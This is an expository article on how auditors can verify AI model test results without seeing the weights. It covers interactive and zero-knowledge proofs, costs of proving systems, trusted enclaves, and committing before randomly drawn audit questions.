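Published test sets for language models have the same weakness, because a developer can train on the questions. Volkswagen prepared for laboratory emissions tests by programming its diesel engines to detect the tests and behave differently during them. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) treats this case as a precedent for AI. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trick called "fairwashing", in which a provider shows the auditor an unbiased model and gives its users a biased one.

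Choosing the questions cleverly may not help either. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) considers a company that may change its model after the audit, provided that it keeps the answers it gave the auditor. *Under Manipulations, Are Some AI Models Harder to Audit?* (Godinot et al., 2024) shows that if such a company's model is flexible enough to fit any data, no choice of questions beats a random sample for estimating whether the model treats groups equally. Large neural networks come close to that flexibility. So an auditor of a large model should probably put less effort into designing a fixed list of questions and more into drawing them at random after the developer can no longer change the model.

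### What a dialogue can achieve

In an interactive proof, a prover makes a claim and a verifier sends random challenges. If the claim is false, the prover will almost certainly fail one of them. Many recent proofs about language models use the sumcheck protocol, an interactive proof for long sums.

Suppose the pump delivered doses of 1, 2, 3 and 5 units within an hour. The total is 11, which is over the limit, but the developer claims 10. The developer has already committed to the doses, and both sides have agreed to represent them by a formula $g$. For these doses, it is

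$$g(x,y) = 1 + 2x + y + xy,$$

which gives the four doses when $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1. The developer knows the formula, while the auditor holds only the commitment.

1. The developer has to send the sum over $y$ as a formula in $x$. The true one is $g(x,0)+g(x,1) = 3+5x$. Its values at $x=0$ and $x=1$ add up to 11, so the developer sends $3+4x$ instead, which gives 10.
2. The auditor picks a random number, say $x=4$. The false formula gives 19 there and the true one 23. The developer now has to defend 19 as the value of $g(4,0)+g(4,1)$.
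3. The true formula for $g(4,y)$ is $9+5y$, whose two values add up to 23. The developer sends $9+y$, which gives the required 19.
4. The auditor picks $y=3$. The developer's formula gives 12. The auditor asks for the committed value of $g(4,3)$, with a proof that it matches the commitment. It is 24, so she rejects the claim.

Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the false formula gives the same value as the true one only if the auditor happens to pick that point. If the developer had known she would choose $x=0$, where $3+4x$ and $3+5x$ agree, it could have sent true formulas from then on and passed. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that a sum of $2^n$ terms takes $n$ rounds, so a million terms take about 20.

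A dialogue can also settle a dispute between two parties. Anchuri and colleagues describe a protocol in which two servers run the same model and disagree about the answer. The auditor asks both what they had computed halfway through, then repeats the question on the half where they first diverge, and so on. In a computation of a million steps, she needs about 20 questions to find the single disputed step, which she can check herself. This works only if at least one server is honest.

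For machine learning more generally, the theory is less encouraging. In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff (2021) ask how much data an auditor needs to check that a model is nearly as good as the best of its kind, with help from an untrusted developer. For one class of models, checking takes far fewer random examples than training, even if the developer sends only a single message. For another, the developer has to choose inputs and find out their labels, but the auditor can use random examples if the two exchange several messages. For some other models, checking takes almost as many examples as training. These results concern simple mathematical functions, so an auditor can't use them to work out how many questions to ask about a chatbot. They do show that dialogue can save a lot of data but doesn't always, and that a single message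 is sometimes enough for a saving.

### Replacing the auditor's questions with a hash

A developer can carry out many interactive proofs alone, using a method that Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published in 1986. It first commits to its answer, then computes the challenge from a hash of the commitment. In the matrix example, the challenge would be

$$r = H(A, B, C).$$

The developer can't choose $r$ freely, because any change to $C$ produces a new, unpredictable $r$. In a longer protocol such as sumcheck, each challenge comes from a hash of everything sent so far. The developer submits the whole exchange as one file. The auditor recomputes the hashes and checks the answers, and anyone else can do the same years later.

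The hash has to cover everything the developer could vary. If $r$ were $H(A,B)$, the developer could compute $r$ before choosing $C$ and then construct a false product that passes the check.

The challenges also have to come from a much larger range than in a live exchange. A developer facing a live auditor gets one attempt, so a one-in-a-million chance of passing with a false product may be small enough. A developer working alone can try millions of false products and submit one that passes. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) calculates with numbers below about $2^{31}$, but for this reason it draws the challenges for the interactive part of the proof from a set of about $2^{124}$ values.

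Scaramuzza and colleagues note that security proofs for this method usually assume an idealised hash function whose outputs behave as if they were truly random. In 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed that the method can fail for some proof systems, allowing a false statement to pass verification. Cryptographers have since proposed changes to prevent this.

### Proving a test score without showing the model

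South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, use non-interactive zero-knowledge proofs to show how well a secret model did on a test. Take the pump's second network, which labels pressure readings "blocked" or "clear". The developer claims that it labels 962 of 1,000 test readings correctly, but won't release the weights $W$. The proof would work like this:

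1. The developer publishes a commitment $c_W$ to the weights. Whoever wrote the test publishes a commitment $c_T$ to the readings and their correct labels, which together form the test set $T$.
2. A program translates the network into a long list of additions, multiplications and table lookups. It also produces a key for making proofs and a much smaller key for checking them.
3. The developer runs the network on the 1,000 readings in the ordinary way and stores the values that the proofs will need.
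4. For each reading, the developer makes a proof that the network behind $c_W$ produces the stated label.
5. A last proof confirms that all 1,000 proofs are valid, compares each label with the correct one behind $c_T$, and counts the matches.

The auditor receives the two commitments, the score and the last proof. If $f_W(x_i)$ is the network's label for reading $x_i$ and $y_i$ is the correct one, the proof shows that the developer knows a $W$ and a $T$ for which

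$$\mathrm{Com}(W)=c_W,\qquad \mathrm{Com}(T)=c_T,\qquad \#\{i : f_W(x_i)=y_i\} = 962,$$

where $\mathrm{Com}$ is the commitment function and $\#$ counts the readings with the right label. The proof hides the weights, though South and colleagues note that their system reveals the general type of network.

The developer has to publish $c_W$ before it sees the test. Otherwise, it could train the network on the 1,000 readings and then give a valid proof of an excellent score.

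A developer can skip the last step and hand over the 1,000 separate proofs. This takes less computation, and the auditor can see which readings the network got wrong. But it also reveals all of the network's answers, which someone could use to train a copy of it. South and colleagues mostly consider public test sets. They point out that a score on a hidden test means nothing by itself, because the reader doesn't know what the test contained.

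Scoring is harder when the answers are long. To prove that a language model wrote working code, without showing the code, the developer would have to prove that the model produced each token in the right order, and then prove what happened when the code ran. If another language model grades the answers, the developer would have to prove that model's calculations too.

### What the proofs cost

The pump's proofs take little time and storage. South and colleagues tested a network with 3,600 parameters, and each proof took 0.3 seconds to make and 0.02 seconds to check, and was about 21 kilobytes. At that rate, 1,000 readings would take five minutes to prove and 20 seconds to check, not counting the last proof.

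Proofs for large models take much more computation because they have to account for every intermediate value. Solberg counts about 600 billion committed values for a single text of 16,384 tokens on a model with 32 billion parameters. Xia and colleagues add that AI chips are built for low-precision arithmetic, while proofs need exact arithmetic with large whole numbers.

Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) were the first to prove runs of models with up to 13 billion parameters, using a system called zkLLM. The auditor chooses the challenges in their protocol as published, so it is interactive. Qu, Sun and colleagues built a non-interactive system in *zkGPT*, and Xia and colleagues report that it took 21.8 seconds on GPT-2. Chen, Tang and Kang (2025) aimed to support many kinds of network with one system in *ZKTorch*. Such general systems are easier to use but typically less efficient, according to *Crypto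 x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026).

The table gives the largest language model for which each source reports a proof. The last row comes from Solberg's description of FlashProve, an Anthropic system.

| Source | Model | What the figures cover | Proving time | Proof size | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 1 token | 2,781 s | 0.7 MB | Yes |
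| Sun and colleagues | LLaMa-2, 13 billion | 2,048 tokens | 803 s | 188 kB | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | LLaMA-2, 7 billion | 1 token | 2,646 s | 22.85 MB | Yes |
| Solberg | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | **No** |
| FlashProve, according to Solberg | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion | 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | about 220 s | 18.8 MB per request | Yes |

The systems ran on different hardware and with different security settings, so their times aren't directly comparable, but the progress is still large. Solberg estimates that zkLLM takes 40 to 64 times as long as Sable per parameter and token.

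Anchuri and colleagues put the usual overhead of cryptographic proofs at no less than 1,000 times the original computation. Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, when both use Sable's whole-number version of the model. One proof for a request of 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents. An auditor who wanted proofs for 1,000 such requests would pay about $64 and wait 26 hours with one graphics processor. The proofs would total about 130 gigabytes and take one processor core more than five hours to check. This is too slow for proving every answer from a busy chatbot, but affordable for a yearly audit.

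Sable's main drawback for a secret model is that each proof reveals a little about the calculation. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights, and 20 tests of 1,000 requests each would produce that many. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default a proof checks only the single token that follows a text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply against a looser rule. That setting doesn't cover random sampling, and it accepts a reply that someone cut short as if it were a complete, shorter reply. Sable covers the whole reply, including the sampling and the point where it stops.

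Checking a proof can be slow too. Chen and colleagues needed more than six days to prove one run of 3D-UNet, a network for three-dimensional images such as medical scans, and four hours to check the proof. Their system also depends on a secret number from a setup ceremony with several participants. Anyone who knew that number could forge proofs. Nobody can recover it if at least one participant was honest, so an auditor who receives such a proof should find out who took part.

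Two systems reduce the developer's wait in other ways. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, so that many machines can work at once. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) is closer to an audit, because it proves that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chose, without proving how the model was trained. Xia and colleagues list its time as 131 seconds for a 512-token text on a 13-billion-parameter model. That figure is the sum of separate measurements of the model's operations on artificial data, so a complete run could take longer.

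### Checking only a few paths

Anchuri and colleagues cut proving time from minutes to milliseconds by accepting a weaker guarantee. The developer commits to every intermediate value of a run with a Merkle tree, the structure that lets an auditor check one log entry without the others. The auditor picks one output value $a_j$ and checks that it follows from the values $a_i$ in the layer before:

$$a_j = \phi\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\,a_i\Big),$$

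where $w_{ij}$ are the weights and $\phi$ is a fixed function such as ReLU. She then picks one of those earlier values at random, checks it the same way, and continues until she reaches the input.

Checking single values at random positions worked badly because the differences between two models showed up mainly in the late layers. Following a path back from the output solved this problem. In tests on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, this method always distinguished models that behaved very differently.

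The formal guarantee covers only the case where a developer swaps in a substantially different model. Anchuri and colleagues tried natural ways of forging a run and all of them failed, but someone may find one that works. The method also reveals some of the model's internal values. It could be worthwhile for an auditor who can repeat it over thousands of answers, but when a single wrong dose could kill a patient, a full proof would be worth the computation it takes.

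### Running the test inside protected hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of a processor that can report, under signature, which code it ran. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the owner of the machine shouldn't be able to read or alter it. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves for a test between a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other:

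1. If the model is too large, one enclave compresses it and signs a statement that the smaller version came from the larger one.
2. Another enclave starts from a public software image and signs a statement of what it is running. The developer and the auditor check the signature with the hardware vendor's public key.
3. The developer uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test questions and scoring program. The enclave runs the test and signs a record that ties hashes of all of these to the score. The record goes into a public log.
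4. Users can later send prompts to the model in an enclave. Each answer comes with a signed statement that it came from the model with that score.

The design has six security goals. The signed record must identify the exact model and the approved version of the audit, and let users confirm that later answers came from that model. The weights and the test data must stay secret, no data may pass from one session to the next, and outsiders must be able to rebuild and inspect the test environment. Schnabl and colleagues accept the remaining risk that someone could copy a model by sending it many prompts.

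Their prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon's cloud and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The same number of processor cores without the enclave cost $2.61, and a graphics processor cost $0.12. The prototype therefore cost about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. The enclave roughly doubled the cost, and the lack of a graphics processor accounts for the rest of the difference. The paper gives the overall ratio as 21.7, but by its own prices that is the ratio for ordinary processors without the enclave. The prototype was also slow, at 1.84 tokens per second compared with 202 on the graphics processor.

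The model had to be compressed to 4 bits to fit in memory. It answered 51.4% of a standard set of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model, so the auditor would have tested a noticeably weaker system. Newer graphics processors offer similar protection. Schnabl and colleagues expect them to reduce the overhead to about five times, but left that for future work.

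An auditor who relies on an enclave has to trust the company behind the hardware, which was Amazon in this prototype. Researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves, for example by giving the processor false information about where its data are stored. Anyone who obtained the signing key could certify a score for a test that never ran. The two sides could run the test on hardware from several companies, so that a forger would have to break all of it, but breaking any one company's hardware would expose the weights and the questions.

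For a large secret model that needs testing now, an enclave is probably more practical. A zero-knowledge proof is better for a dispute between parties who don't trust the same chip maker. It also stays valid if someone later finds a flaw in the hardware, whereas an enclave's old signed records might then be forgeries.

### What a valid proof or signature leaves open

Suppose the proof about the pump's pressure network is valid, so the network behind $c_W$ did label 962 of 1,000 readings correctly. If all the readings came from adults lying still, the result is little help to a nurse with a restless child. South and colleagues say that such a certificate is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". The same limitation applies to an enclave, which would have signed the same score on the same unsuitable test.

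The certificate also doesn't show which network is in the pump on the ward. For an online service, South and colleagues suggest that users challenge the provider to prove that the committed model gave a particular answer. If a provider secretly used another model for 1% of its answers, 300 random challenges would catch it about 95% of the time. The provider can answer at once and make the proof later if it stores the values the proof needs. If a device has no network connection, someone still has to read out its software.

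Sable's proofs cover a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, so that every calculation is exact. If even an honest provider proves a score with this version but serves the ordinary model, the proof doesn't cover what users get. On a standard collection of text, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B predicted the same next token as the ordinary model at only 86.3% of positions. The approximate checks on logged answers described earlier avoid this problem because they use the ordinary model, but they have to allow for small differences.

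Neither method can explain an unexpected result. Suppose 30 of the network's 38 errors involved one type of pressure sensor. The combined proof would show only the total, just as a high overall score for face recognition can hide much worse results for women or people with darker skin. The auditor could see the pattern from the separate proofs, but she still couldn't tell whether the sensor was faulty, the labels were wrong or that type was missing from the training data.

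### Committing early and drawing the questions later

An auditor can keep most of the benefit of unexpected questions without a conversation if they come from a public source of randomness. The US standards institute NIST publishes a new random number every minute, and a network of organisations called drand produces others jointly. An audit could use them as follows:

1. The developer deposits commitments to the model and its logs with an outside party. It may make only one deposit per system, so that it can't pick the best of several.
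2. The auditor deposits a commitment to a large, secret collection of test questions, so that she can't tailor them to the developer's model afterwards.
3. Both sides agree in writing which future random number they will use, for example the one published at noon a week later, and which program will turn it into a list of log entries and questions.
4. After the draw, the auditor reveals the selected questions. The developer submits the log entries, the answers and the proofs in one package. Anything it fails to produce counts against it.

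This requires slightly more than a single submission, because the developer first makes a deposit and the auditor has to reveal her questions. But neither side can adapt its part to what the other has sent.

When the auditor checks only a sample, selecting it with a random number published after the deposit is much safer than selecting it with a hash of the log. Suppose 1% of the entries in the pump's log are false, and she compares 300 of them with the nurses' written records. There is about a 5% chance that the sample contains no false entries. If a hash selects the sample, the developer can change a meaningless character in the log and try again. After 20 attempts or so, the developer will probably have a version whose sample looks clean. A number published after the deposit allows only one attempt. The same applies to the path checks of Anchuri and colleagues.

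The operator of the random source could tell the developer the number in advance, which would let the developer prepare for the draw. Combining numbers from two independent sources makes this harder. The collection of questions also has to be much larger than the sample and stay secret, or the developer can train on all of it.

The agreement should still give the auditor a limited right to ask questions afterwards. It could allow ten written questions, only about results close to a threshold, errors that cluster in one group, or data that the documentation doesn't explain. The auditor should record her first result before asking anything, then add the questions and answers to the evidence package so that a second auditor can see what changed her mind. For the 30 errors with one type of sensor, one question might be enough to learn that the supplier had changed the part in June.
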